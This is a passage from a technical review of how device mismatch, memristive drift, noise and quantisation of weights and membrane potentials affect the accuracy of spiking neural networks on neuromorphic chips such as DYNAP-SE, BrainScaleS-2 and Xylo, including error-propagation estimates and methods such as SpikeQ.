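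Sun and colleagues plotted accuracy against the fraction of flipped spikes, and the results of all four versions fell on one curve. The rank correlation was −0.99, where −1 means that more flipped spikes always came with lower accuracy. Accuracy correlated far more weakly with the mean squared error. The sign-reversal test is the most convincing evidence because it changed which errors crossed the threshold without changing their size.

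The relationship may be weaker in other networks. In four time steps, a constant error has little time to build up, and a neuron can fire at most four times. Over hundreds of steps, many flipped spikes could be small shifts in timing like those in the third row of the table, which leave the spike count unchanged and may do less harm. The errors were also artificial. Mismatch gives each neuron a different error that depends on which of its inputs are active, and no physical error changes sign to avoid the threshold.

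The experiment covered only one network and one dataset, and Sun and colleagues later found an exception when they tested low-precision membrane potentials. With 4-bit potentials on CIFAR-100 and the simpler CIFAR-10, the existing rounding methods that flipped fewer spikes were not always more accurate. How much a flipped spike reduces accuracy also seems to depend on the task. Sun and colleagues suggest that a network has more redundancy to tolerate flipped spikes when it only has to tell a few very different classes apart.

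The count of flipped spikes in those later tests covered all neurons and time steps, and included flips caused by earlier flips. It therefore measures how far the network's activity departed from the error-free run, but not how many spikes the weight errors flipped directly.

### From one layer to the next

The threshold can turn a small error into a much larger one. If the threshold is 1 and an error lowers a neuron's peak potential from 1.01 to 0.99, the neuron does not fire, and every neuron it connects to loses the full weight of that connection. The same error has no effect on the next layer if it lowers the peak from 0.97 to 0.95, because the neuron would not have fired anyway.

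A simple estimate shows when flipped spikes multiply. Suppose the neurons in the next layer have no leak and use a soft reset, and their leftover potentials are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the threshold ϑ. One extra input spike of weight w then gives a neuron an extra output spike with probability w/ϑ. If the extra spike reaches 100 neurons through weights of 0.02ϑ, it causes two extra spikes on average. After five such layers, one extra spike becomes 32 on average. With weights of 0.005ϑ, it causes half a spike on average, and the disturbance usually dies out.

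This spread is a branching process, the kind of model also used for chain reactions. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) applies it to recurrent networks of simple on–off neurons to study how many further flips one flip triggers on average within one time constant.

Moser and Lunglmayr's limit for whole networks covers the worst case instead of the average. The limit for each neuron is the sum of its inputs' possible errors, each multiplied by the size of that input's weight, rounded up to a whole spike. (With leak, the factor γ enters before the rounding.) If 100 neurons without leak may each be off by one spike and their weights are 0.02, the limit for a neuron in the next layer is two spikes, and it doubles with every further layer of this kind. With weights of 0.005, it stays at one spike per neuron, however many layers follow. The limit is usually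 far too pessimistic because it is calculated as if all the errors pushed in the same direction.

Some networks correct a distorted signal as it passes through them. In *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms*, Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014) simulated a synfire chain, in which a volley of nearly simultaneous spikes travels from one group of neurons to the next. The chain had six groups, each with 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory neurons. A strong enough volley settled at about one spike per excitatory neuron, and a weaker one died out.

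Random weight errors reduced the range of volleys that reached the end and made it harder to predict which ones would. Most of this damage came from the background input, which each neuron received through a single synapse. If that weight was too large, the neuron was permanently too excitable and sometimes fired by itself. With this effect corrected, the chain tolerated weight errors of up to 50%. Inside the chain, each neuron adds up spikes from many neurons in the previous group, so the errors in those weights largely cancel.

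The same weakness appeared in a simulated memory network of 2,673 neurons. At 50% weight noise, some neurons fell silent and others fired far too often, again because each neuron received its background input through a single synapse. With 100 background sources per neuron, the network recovered most of its functions.

### Recurrent connections

A flipped spike can do no more harm in a feedforward network once its effects have passed the output layer, but recurrent connections can carry those effects back to the neurons that caused them and sustain them for as long as the network runs.

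*Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) examines the effect of losing a single spike in a simulated recurrent LIF network. The neurons that miss an inhibitory spike fire slightly more readily, and the network produces one extra spike to make up for the lost one. This takes about 1/(K · ν), where K is the number of inputs per neuron and ν is the average firing rate. For 100 inputs firing at 10 Hz, that is 1 ms. The average firing rate therefore hardly changes, but the pattern of which neuron fires when diverges exponentially from the original.

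Very small disturbances in the same network die out. The probability that a disturbance of size ε causes the patterns to separate is close to

P = 1 − exp(−ε/ε₀)

where ε₀ is a characteristic size for the network. A disturbance of a tenth of ε₀ has a 10% chance of doing so, and one equal to ε₀ has a 63% chance.

*Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) traces the separation to pairs of spikes very close together in time. As the disturbance grows, the spike times at first shift smoothly. At a critical size, an inhibitory spike arrives just early enough to delay another neuron's spike, so the time of the delayed spike jumps. In one simulated example, a disturbance just below the critical size faded away, while one just above it began to grow after about 3 ms. Eventually the two runs were no more alike than runs from randomly chosen starting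 points.

These simulations disturb the network once, whereas a wrong weight disturbs it every time its input spikes. *A discrete time neural network model with spiking neurons* (2007) deals with permanent weight changes. A change small enough to leave the sequence of spike patterns the same alters the network's long-term behaviour only slightly, but if the sequence changes, that behaviour can be completely different.

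An experiment on a physical chip also suggests that recurrent connections let small errors, in this case temporal noise, build up. Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks*, ran a network of 192 inhibitory neurons on Spikey, an analogue chip from Heidelberg. With the recurrent connections in place, repeated runs with identical settings produced different activity. They then cut the recurrent connections and played the recorded spikes of one run back into the same synapses. Noise still disturbed the neurons, but their activity kept returning to the recorded course. The recurrent runs also started from uncontrolled initial states, so the comparison is imperfect.

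A recurrent network may still classify correctly after its exact spike pattern has changed if its output depends mainly on spike counts. In simulations by Pagkalos and Poirazi, recurrent networks trained on spike counts retained more of their accuracy than non-recurrent networks trained with surrogate gradients, at every level of weight noise added after training. This shows that a recurrent network can be the more robust of two designs, but it does not isolate the effect of recurrence, because the networks also differed in training method and time step.

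### A cortical model under weight noise

The 2014 study with the synfire chain also includes an early systematic test of weight errors in recurrent networks. Petrovici and colleagues simulated a simplified patch of cortex with 3,920 excitatory and inhibitory neurons and random, mostly local connections. After a brief initial stimulus, the network stayed active without further input. They gave the weights Gaussian errors with ζ from 0.1 to 0.5, and set a weight to zero if the error changed its sign. They repeated this for many combinations of excitatory and inhibitory strength.

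Weight noise increased the number of combinations at which the network stayed active. The average firing rate rose with the noise, most of all where excitation was weak, and changed little where the neurons already fired fast. Without noise, every neuron had the same number of inputs with the same weights, and the standard deviation of the firing rates was less than 20% of their mean. Noise increased this spread, especially in networks with high firing rates. It also made the neurons fire less in step with one another. The correlation between pairs of neurons, which was only 0.01 to 0.03 without noise, fell in proportion to the noise.

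Petrovici and colleagues then simulated a version with 22,445 neurons on a detailed software model of the BrainScaleS hardware. The simulation included 20% weight noise and lacked 28.1% of the connections, which did not fit on the modeled hardware. The average firing rate rose from 13.4 to 15.5 Hz, and the spread of rates rose from 11% to 73% of the mean. The missing connections probably caused much of this, since they affected both measures more than weight noise did in the smaller network.

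To correct the errors, the experimenters compared each neuron's firing rate with the target, adjusted its threshold accordingly and ran the network again. After ten rounds, the average rate was 13.6 Hz and the spread was 21%. This kind of correction depends on the errors staying the same from one run to the next.

Stable firing rates are only weak evidence that a trained network is robust to weight errors. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (2021) reports that simulated cortical networks keep their firing statistics under coarse weights only if the mean and variance of each neuron's total input stay the same. If the number of inputs varies enough between neurons, even replacing every weight with the average weight preserves the statistics. A trained classifier would lose most of what it had learned under the same replacement.

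Variation between circuits can make neurons fire either less or more in step. On the physical Spikey chip, Pfeil and colleagues varied how much the neurons differed from one another. Larger differences made the neurons respond less similarly to shared inputs, but also weakened the inhibitory feedback that helps them fire independently, so the overall correlation could rise.

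## Device mismatch, memory-cell variation and drift

The examples so far were based on assumed weight errors of 10% to 50%. On physical DYNAP-SE chips, weights with the same setting differ by 14% to 30% because of variation between individual transistors.

### Why identical transistors differ

The voltage on a transistor's gate controls the current through the transistor. The current becomes large once this voltage exceeds the transistor's threshold voltage V_T, which is distinct from the neuron's firing threshold ϑ. Manufacturers adjust V_T by adding small amounts of other elements to the silicon under the gate. The added atoms, called dopants, end up in random positions, so two neighbouring transistors rarely contain the same number of them. *Transistor matching in analog CMOS applications* (Pelgrom, Tuinhout and Vertregt, 1998) identifies this variation in dopant number as the most important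 cause of mismatch in V_T. Small variations in the transistors' dimensions also contribute.

If a gate covers N dopants on average, the actual number varies by about √N, which is a fraction 1/√N of the total. Since N is proportional to the area of the gate, larger transistors match better. Engineers call the relation Pelgrom's law:

σ(ΔV_T) = A / √(W · L)

Here ΔV_T is the difference in threshold voltage between two transistors of the same design, W and L are the gate's width and length, and A is a constant that depends on the manufacturing process. Reducing the spread of ΔV_T tenfold takes a hundred times the area. Pelgrom and colleagues show measurements that follow the law in a process with 0.18 µm features, the same feature size as DYNAP-SE. Transistors near the smallest size the process could print varied more than the law predicts. For transistors that are far apart, *Exploiting Inherent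 Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) adds a term that grows with the distance between them.

Greater precision requires more area, so designers enlarge transistors selectively. *Scaling mixed-signal neuromorphic processors to 28 nm FD-SOI technologies* (2019) describes a 28 nm neuron circuit in which the transistors that carry small currents have lengths of 100 or 200 nm, and those most critical for mismatch measure 500 by 500 nm. The neuron occupies about 20 square micrometres, excluding its capacitor.

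### From millivolts to a percentage

DYNAP-SE and many similar chips save power by keeping the gate voltage below V_T. A tiny current still flows, and it depends exponentially on the voltage:

I = I₀ · exp( κ · (V_G − V_T) / U_T )

V_G is the gate voltage, I₀ is a constant of the transistor, and κ, typically about 0.7, describes how strongly the gate controls the current. U_T is the thermal voltage, about 25 mV at room temperature. If V_T is too low by ΔV, the current is too large by a factor of exp(κ · ΔV/U_T). For ΔV = 5 mV, this factor is exp(0.14), or 1.15. The table below uses a round value of 5 mV·µm for A.

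| Gate area | Standard deviation of ΔV_T | Current error if V_T is one standard deviation too low | Current error if V_T is one standard deviation too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 µm² | 10 mV | +32% | −24% |
| 1 µm² | 5 mV | +15% | −13% |
| 4 µm² | 2.5 mV | +7% | −7% |
| 16 µm² | 1.25 mV | +4% | −3% |

Above threshold, the current grows roughly with the square of V_G − V_T. With the gate 200 mV above threshold, a 5 mV error changes the current by only about 5%. Mismatch is therefore more prominent below threshold, but according to *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (2014), it is a critical problem in any analogue neural network.

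Below threshold, an error in V_T multiplies the transistor's current by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.15, a current of 1 nA becomes 1.15 nA, and one of 10 nA becomes 11.5 nA. The error is proportional to the current, which is the physical reason for describing weight errors by a mismatch level ζ. The factor follows a log-normal distribution, which is slightly skewed. It is always positive, so it never turns a positive weight negative. The Gaussian model of Büchel and colleagues approximates this distribution closely when ζ is small.

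Time constants depend on such currents too. For DYNAP-SE2, the successor to DYNAP-SE, Richter, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DYNAP-SE2*, give the time constant of the basic filter circuit as

τ = C · U_T / (κ · I_τ)

where C is a capacitance and I_τ a current that the user sets. With a capacitor of 1 pF, a time constant of 10 ms requires a current of only 3.6 pA. If mismatch makes that current 15% too large, the time constant falls to 8.7 ms.

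A synapse combines several of these errors. In the circuits that Richter and colleagues describe, the height of the response to one spike is proportional to the product of two currents and a pulse length. If each of the three has an independent error of 10%, their product has an error of about 17%. This may explain why weights vary more than most other parameters on physical chips.

### Measured mismatch on DYNAP-SE

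Zendrikov, Solinas and Indiveri (2023), in *Brain-inspired methods for achieving robust computation in heterogeneous mixed-signal neuromorphic processing systems*, measured the circuits of a physical DYNAP-SE chip with a computer-controlled oscilloscope. The 256 neurons in a core share the same settings, so differences between them came from the circuits. Spread below is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is ζ for weights.

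| Quantity | Spread | How the experimenters measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14–30% | Height of the response to an input spike, with the neuron's own time constant set very short |
| Neuron time constant | 18% | Decay of the potential after a small constant current stops |
| Synapse time constant | 7–10% | Decay of the response between input spikes |
| Refractory period (the pause after a spike) | 8% | Time from the reset until the potential starts to rise again |
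| Time to first spike | 9% | Delay after a constant current starts |

The spread in weight, neuron time constant and refractory period stayed roughly the same in percentage terms across four settings. Büchel and colleagues likewise found on a mixed-signal chip that the standard deviation grew linearly with the intended value. Both results support the proportional model for this type of chip.

Zendrikov and colleagues did not measure the firing threshold separately, but it affects the time to first spike. In a plain LIF neuron under constant current, raising the threshold by 1% increases this time by at least 1%. If the other errors are independent of the threshold, a 9% spread in the time to first spike means the thresholds vary by at most about 9%. This limit is only approximate, because the neuron circuits on DYNAP-SE are more complex than the LIF model.

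The threshold also contributed to variation in simulations of another circuit. In *Ultra-Low-Power FDSOI Neural Circuits for Extreme-Edge Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2020), 500 simulated copies of a neuron fired at about 70 Hz with a spread of 13%. Most of the spread came from the leak circuit and the two transistors that compare the neuron's state with its threshold.

Measurements of the same parameter can differ. *Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers* (2021) reports synapse time constants of 30 ± 4 ms on one DYNAP-SE core, a spread of 13% rather than 7–10%. In some circuits, the percentage spread also changes with the input current. *Liquid State Machine with Dendritically Enhanced Readout for Low-power, Neuromorphic VLSI Implementations* (2014) reports simulations of a circuit that squares its input current, in which the spread of the output fell from 18% at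 an input of 20 nA to 11% at 100 nA.

Zendrikov and colleagues found that errors in different parameters were generally uncorrelated on the chip they measured. For example, a neuron with a long time constant was no more likely than others to have strong weights. A simulation can therefore draw each parameter's error independently.

### What calibration can remove

Calibration means measuring a chip's errors and changing its settings to compensate. It can correct errors that stay the same over time, if the chip has a setting for them.

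Part of the mismatch shifts all the circuits on a chip in the same direction. Developers can remove it by adjusting the shared bias settings, so *Liquid State Machine with Dendritically Enhanced Readout for Low-power, Neuromorphic VLSI Implementations* leaves it out of its simulations. *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (2024) describes a small classifier that was trained in simulation and then run on a physical DYNAP-SE chip. Each chip needed one manual calibration before deployment.

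Differences between neurons on the same chip are just as permanent but harder to correct. DYNAP-SE2 has 1,024 neurons with 64 synapses each. Richter and colleagues estimate that controlling every neuron and synapse individually would take around one million parameters. Most parameters therefore apply to a whole core of 256 neurons, so adjusting one to speed up a slow neuron also affects the other 255. Measurements cited in *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* show that calibration can leave errors even on chips that operate above threshold.

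Calibration cannot correct temporal noise because the noise differs from one use to the next. Zendrikov and colleagues found that neurons on DYNAP-SE spiked irregularly under constant input and fired at different rates when the same input was repeated. Averaging over time or over several neurons reduces such errors.

Thermal noise, one source of temporal noise, is usually much smaller than mismatch. Pelgrom and colleagues compare the two by treating the error in V_T as a voltage on the gate's capacitance. The energy of this error is proportional to C_ox · A², where C_ox is the capacitance per unit of gate area. The gate area cancels out because a larger gate has a smaller voltage error but a larger capacitance. This energy was about a hundred times the thermal noise energy, so the mismatch voltage was about ten times the thermal noise voltage. Enlarging the transistor reduces both voltages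 but does not change their ratio.

Temperature shifts affect the whole chip at once. *Subthreshold analog circuit design for large-scale, low-power, spiking neuromorphic systems* identifies subthreshold circuits' exponential sensitivity to temperature and threshold-voltage mismatch as a major issue that Neurogrid, an earlier large-scale system, did not fully address. Circuit design can remove much of the temperature effect. DYNAP-SE, for example, generates its bias currents with a temperature-compensated circuit. The circuits in *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) pass values only through current mirrors, which copy a current at a fixed ratio, so the values do not depend on temperature.

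Some temperature dependence can remain even if the bias currents are stable, because U_T is proportional to absolute temperature. Warming a chip from 17 °C to 37 °C lengthens the time constant in the formula above by 7%. The differences between neurons change much less. A 5 mV error in V_T that made a current 15% too large at 17 °C makes it 14% too large at 37 °C. A calibration made at one temperature should therefore need only one correction, shared by all neurons, at another.

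Drift is a slow change that continues after calibration. Recalibration can correct the drift that has accumulated, but the chip will need it again later. Drift matters most in memristive chips.

### Programming error and read noise

A memory cell's conductance cannot be negative, so memristive chips commonly represent a weight by the difference between two cells:

w = s · (G⁺ − G⁻)

where s converts conductance into weight. Each cell contributes its own error. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the error of the difference is √2 times that of one cell, even if the difference itself is small.

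Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons*, measured programming errors on a physical spiking chip with a 128 × 24 array of cells. They programmed the cells by write-verify, which repeatedly applies a pulse and reads the conductance until it is close enough to the target, in this case within 5 µS (microsiemens, a unit of conductance). The final errors had a standard deviation of 5.47 µS. The standard deviation could not have exceeded 5 µS if every cell had ended within the tolerance, so some cells must have missed it.

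Wang and colleagues tested the stability of conductances from 10 to 150 µS. An error of 5.47 µS is 4% of the highest value but 55% of the lowest. For a weight stored in two cells, the error is about 7.7 µS. About 5.5% of the cells were stuck at almost no conductance.

They then tested a three-layer network that recognises 11 hand and arm gestures. Only the last layer ran on the chip, while software emulated the first two using measured properties of the hardware. Accuracy was 93.06%, compared with 98.26% for the network without hardware errors. To separate the causes, they replaced either the memory cells or the neuron circuits with ideal versions. The cells' errors lowered accuracy by 3.43 percentage points on average and the neuron circuits' errors by 3.19, so perfect weights would have solved only about half of the problem.

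Stuck cells made the network less tolerant of programming errors. In simulations with 6% stuck cells, accuracy stayed above 93% up to a conductance error of 6 µS. On an earlier chip from the same laboratory, 99.8% of the cells worked, and at that yield a 6 µS error would lower accuracy by 2.78 percentage points.

In phase-change memory, another kind of memristive cell, the programming error depends on the target. Büchel and colleagues used a statistical model of such cells to simulate a non-spiking image classifier. For a target g, given as a fraction of the maximum conductance of 25 µS, the programming error has a standard deviation in µS of

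σ_P = −1.1731 · g² + 1.9650 · g + 0.2635

The error grows with the conductance, but much less than proportionally. It is 1.06 µS (4% of the target) at the maximum conductance and 0.45 µS (18%) at a tenth of the maximum.

Programming error stays in place until someone reprograms the cell. Read noise makes each reading slightly different because the current through the cell fluctuates, so measuring the cell once and storing a correction won't remove this noise. In the same model, read noise increases slowly with the time since programming. For a cell at maximum conductance, it rises from 3.4% of the conductance after one second to 5.0% after a year.

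### Conductance drift

In some cells, the conductance falls over time according to a power law:

G(t) = G₀ · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

G₀ is the conductance at a reference time t₀ after programming, and ν is the drift coefficient. With ν = 0.05, a millionfold increase in time multiplies the conductance by

(10⁶)^(−0.05) = 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50

A cell first read one second after programming would lose half its conductance in 11.6 days. With a drift exponent of ν = 0.005, it would lose only 7%.

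The conductance falls by the same fraction, 11% for ν = 0.05, with each tenfold increase in the time since programming, so drift slows as the cell ages. Between one day and two days after programming, the conductance falls by only 3.4%. A calibration made one day after programming therefore stays accurate much longer than one made after one second.

Wang and colleagues saw no noticeable drift in 15 memory cells made of tantalum oxide rather than phase-change material. They programmed the cells to different conductances and read them repeatedly for 24 hours.

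If all cells drift by the same fraction, a neuron can compensate exactly. Suppose every weight shrinks to a fraction c of its original value. The LIF equations add up weighted inputs, so the current and the membrane potential also shrink to a fraction c. If the developer lowers the threshold from ϑ to c · ϑ, the firing condition becomes

c · Û(t) > c · ϑ

which is the same as Û(t) > ϑ. The neuron fires at the same time steps as before. A soft reset must subtract the new threshold, and any constant bias current has to shrink by the same fraction. Amplifying the summed input by 1/c has the same effect. In the phase-change simulations of Büchel and colleagues, a correction of this kind, called global drift compensation, rescales the output of each array.

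A single scaling factor cannot correct cells that drift at different rates. For example, a neuron with inputs of +3 and −2 receives a total of 1. If both weights drift at ν = 0.05, both inputs halve after a millionfold increase in time, and doubling their sum restores the total to 1. If the positive weight drifts at ν = 0.04 and the negative one at 0.06, the same correction gives 1.70. If the rates are swapped, it gives 0.32, and a neuron with a threshold of 1 would no longer fire.

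Adjusting this neuron's own threshold could make it respond correctly to this pair of inputs again. But the new threshold is wrong when only one input is active or when the input strengths change, because adjusting the threshold doesn't restore the original ratio between the weights.

After a shared correction based on the average coefficient ν̄, each cell still has an error factor of (t/t₀)^(−(ν − ν̄)). If the coefficients vary between cells with a standard deviation σ_ν, the remaining relative error is approximately

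σ_ν · ln(t/t₀)

For σ_ν = 0.01, this spread is 14% after a millionfold increase in time. Uneven drift therefore acts like slowly growing device mismatch. Büchel and colleagues simulated up to a year of drift in the phase-change classifier and attribute the continuing accuracy loss under global compensation to this unevenness.

### Drift and bit errors in a simulated spiking network

Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, mainly studied whether an attacker could reconstruct typical inputs from a deployed network. To prepare for this, they tested how hardware errors affect the accuracy of a spiking network that classifies handwritten digits. They simulated all of the hardware. The basic model included 10% variation between cells, 5% noise from cycle to cycle and drift with ν = 0.005. These errors lowered accuracy only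 from 96.31% to 95.9%.

The network lost little accuracy as long as the drift coefficient ν stayed below 0.05. At the drift setting chosen for closer study, its accuracy was 95.6%. The limit of 0.05 does not apply directly to other chips, because the size of the error also depends on the time since programming and on how evenly the cells drift.

Bit errors did more damage, and those in the most significant bits lowered accuracy far more than those in the least significant bits. Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit number changes its value by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128, about half the range. Sorrentino and colleagues' main example, an error at bit position 6, reduced accuracy to 73.0%. If the positions count from 0, this bit is worth 64, a quarter of an 8-bit range.

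Random noise in the firing threshold also lowered accuracy, to 81.5%, and random weight noise lowered it to 78.9%. Sorrentino and colleagues chose the settings to cover mild to severe damage, so these percentages do not show which errors are most dangerous on a real chip, where high-order bit errors might be rare but drift might occur every day.

### Three models of weight error

Simulations of weight errors mostly use one of three models, each with a Gaussian error of mean zero:

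- Constant spread: every weight has the same standard deviation σ.
- Spread proportional to each weight: the standard deviation is ζ · |w|.
- Spread proportional to the largest weight: every weight in a layer has the standard deviation η · w_max, where w_max is the size of the layer's largest weight.

The models differ in the effect of multiplying all weights and thresholds by the same number. Like uniform drift, this scaling leaves the spikes of an error-free network unchanged. The table shows the relative errors for a weight of 0.5, the largest in its layer, and a weight of 0.05 in the same layer. Multiplying by 10 changes these weights to 5 and 0.5.

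| Error model | Errors of the large and small weight | Errors after multiplying weights and thresholds by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, σ = 0.05 | 10% and 100% | 1% and 10% |
| Proportional to each weight, ζ = 0.1 | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
| Proportional to the largest weight, η = 0.1 | 10% and 100% | 10% and 100% |

When the spread of weight errors is the same for all weights, using larger weights is an easy way to make a network more robust. Büchel and colleagues showed this in non-spiking networks, using weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. During training, they pushed the weights of one network up to a magnitude of 2.0 and held those of another at 0.2. The two were about equally accurate without noise. With noise, the first became more and more robust as its weights grew, while the second continued to perform poorly.

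Training can also produce this remedy, larger weights, by itself. When Büchel and colleagues trained networks against weight changes, the weights grew if the changes were of constant size but not if they were proportional to each weight. A training method that seems to make networks robust to constant noise may therefore only have enlarged the weights, which would not help on a chip like DYNAP-SE.

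Even where the spread is constant, a memory cell's maximum conductance limits how far the weights can be scaled up. Developers usually scale them so that the largest one uses the full range. A constant error in conductance is then a fixed fraction of the largest weight, so the constant model becomes the largest-weight model. Clipping the weights during training still helps because it makes the largest weights smaller relative to the rest.

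The programming error of Wang and colleagues gives an η of about 0.05 if the largest weight corresponds to 150 µS and every pair of cells has an error of 7.7 µS. The largest weights are then more accurate than on DYNAP-SE, where ζ is 0.14 to 0.30. But a weight one tenth as large has an error of about 50% on the memristive chip, compared with 14% to 30% on DYNAP-SE.

The proportional model and memristive arrays differ most for weights of zero, which have no error under the proportional model. In a memristive array, every crossing of a row and a column holds a pair of cells, and a pair programmed to zero still has an error. If 100 inputs with zero weights spike together, their summed error has a standard deviation of about half the largest weight. A network with many near-zero weights can therefore be robust under ζ but fragile in a memristive array.

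## Quantisation of weights and membrane potentials

A digital chip has no device mismatch, but it stores each weight in a few bits and so must round it. Mixed-signal chips such as BrainScaleS-2 also store weights as bits, so their weights have both rounding and mismatch errors.

### Step size, clipping and bit width

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PTQ4SNN*, give the usual rule for rounding a weight w to b bits:

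q = clip( round(w/s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1 )

ŵ = s · q

The chip stores the whole number q, and ŵ is the effective weight. The step size s is the distance between neighbouring quantisation levels. If q falls outside the range that b bits can represent, clipping sets it to the nearest end of that range.

With 4 bits, the integer q runs from −8 to 7. At a step of 0.125, the levels run from −1 to 0.875. A weight of 0.30 is 2.4 steps, which rounds to 2 steps, or 0.25. A weight of 1.2 is 9.6 steps, which clips to 7 steps, or 0.875. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, but clipping can move it by any amount. At a fixed bit width, a smaller step reduces the rounding error but clips more weights.

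If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, the rounding error has a standard deviation of s/√12, or 0.29 steps. The table is for levels from −1 to one step below 1.

| Bit width | Levels | Step | Standard deviation of the rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.144 |

The rounding error does not shrink with the weight, so rounding resembles the model in which the spread of the error is proportional to the largest weight, with η of about 0.036 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.05 is rounded to 0, an error of 100%. A weight of exactly 0 has no rounding error, although it would have an error in a memristive array.

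On a chip with both mismatch and rounding errors, extra bits mainly help the small weights. At ζ = 0.2, a weight of 0.8 has a mismatch error of 0.16, much larger than the 4-bit rounding error of 0.036. A weight of 0.08 has a mismatch error of only 0.016, so rounding is the larger error.

### An error known in advance

Rounding error is known before deployment and is the same on every chip, so a developer can run the rounded network in software and choose roundings whose effects cancel. Suppose four inputs with weights of 0.29 spike together and the threshold is 1. The weights sum to 1.16, so the neuron fires. With a step of 0.2, each weight rounds to 0.2, the sum falls to 0.8 and the neuron does not fire. Rounding two of the weights up to 0.4 instead gives a sum of 1.2, so the neuron fires, although those two weights are further from their trained values than if they had been rounded down.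 Mismatch errors differ between chips, so a developer cannot offset them this way without first measuring the individual chip.

This advantage has to be used, because rounding is not inherently milder than random error. *Temporal-Coded Deep Spiking Neural Network with Easy Training and Robust Performance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a simulated first-spike network that correctly classified 68.8% of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 65.2% after rounding to 4 bits and retraining, and 65.43% with random weight noise of nominally equal size. The sizes were matched by a rule of thumb of 6 decibels per bit, so the comparison is rough. Retraining may also have lowered accuracy by itself, since the network had already dropped to 66.1% at 8 bits, where rounding errors are tiny.

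The same researchers simulated a neuron circuit with two inputs and measured how far rounding moved its output spike. The shift was 0.27% of the spike time at 8 bits and 0.96% at 4 bits. They attribute large shifts partly to neurons whose summed weights barely exceed the threshold, which corresponds to the small surplus δ described earlier.

### What current chips store

Loihi 2, Intel's successor to Loihi, stores weights of at most 8 bits, according to *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026). *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) reports up to 24 bits for the internal states of its neurons. Xylo Audio 3, a digital chip for sound recognition, has 8-bit weights and 16-bit states. BrainScaleS-2 has 6-bit weights, and its membrane potential is an analogue voltage that needs no rounding.

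Digital chips also round the leak. On Xylo Audio 3, as Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe in *HyVox*, the synaptic current I decays in each time step by the rule

I ← I − ⌊ I / 2^d ⌋

where d is a whole number from 1 to 8. Dividing by a power of two only requires shifting the bits. With d = 4, a current of 100 falls to 94, close to the exact 93.75. But at a current of 15, the fraction rounds down to 0 and the decay stops. The remaining current keeps flowing into the membrane potential at every step, although an exponential decay would have brought it towards zero. Such errors accumulate over the 293 time steps that the chip needs for three seconds of speech.

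### Rounding during training

Quantisation-aware training applies the rounding in every forward pass, so that the network learns weights that work after rounding. Backpropagation then meets the same obstacle as with the spike. The rounded weight is a staircase function of the original one, so its derivative is zero except at the jumps. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats this derivative as 1 in the backward pass:

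∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ

Here L is the loss. The computer keeps a full-precision copy of each weight and applies the updates to it. With a quantisation step of 0.125, a weight of 0.30 acts as 0.25 in the forward pass. Two updates of +0.01 bring the copy to 0.32, past the midpoint of 0.3125, and the weight then acts as 0.375. Small updates can therefore add up even though most of them do not change the rounded weight.

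Zhou and colleagues trained their networks this way in stages, at 32, 8, 4 and finally 2 bits. The loss of accuracy between 32 and 2 bits was largest on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. It fell from 99.33% to 99.11% on handwritten digits and from 92.68% to 90.93% on CIFAR-10.

A network trained with rounded weights and leak may still behave differently on the chip. Addy and colleagues used Xylo's integer arithmetic to train a network to identify speakers, but it lost half its accuracy when they mapped it to the chip's configuration. Their training ignored that Xylo delays spikes by one time step between layers, limits each hidden neuron to 31 spikes per step and clips states that exceed 16 bits.

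They therefore wrote a software replica of the chip's neuron update and trained the network through it. The replica matched 99.8% of the hidden neurons' spike counts in the chip's cycle-accurate simulator. Training with it raised accuracy on unfamiliar speakers from 31% to 61%. The finished system also has a trained output layer and averages over several recordings. On the physical chip, it identified the right member of a 20-person household 96.7% of the time, at least as often as the software model. Addy and colleagues note that such a replica is possible because a digital chip computes deterministically, whereas no simulator reproduces the mismatch of an analogue chip such as BrainScaleS-2.

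### Rounding after training

Quantisation-aware training repeats the full training for every bit width and needs the original data. Post-training quantisation starts from a finished network and chooses the levels using a small set of unlabelled examples, often about a thousand. GPTQ and BRECQ, which were developed for non-spiking networks, look for roundings that keep the output of each layer or group of layers close to the original.

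SpikeQ, a post-training quantisation method by Sun and colleagues, looks for ways to round values that keep the spikes close to those of the original network. They chose this goal because, when they injected errors, accuracy was far more closely related to the number of flipped spikes than to the size of the errors.

SpikeQ works through the network layer by layer. For each candidate rounding, it simulates the layer's neurons over all time steps and computes a loss with three terms.

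The spike-count term compares the number of spikes N̂ᵢ of each neuron i with two references:

L_count = ρ · Σᵢ |N̂ᵢ − Nᵢ(full)| + (1 − ρ) · Σᵢ |N̂ᵢ − Nᵢ(local)|

Nᵢ(full) is the count in the original network. Nᵢ(local) is the count the neuron would produce with its original weights but the inputs it now receives from the earlier, already rounded layers. If the full count is 5, the local count is 4 and the rounded neuron fires 6 times, then ρ = 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.5. Sun and colleagues use ρ = 0.5 at 2 bits and 0.25 at 3 and 4 bits.

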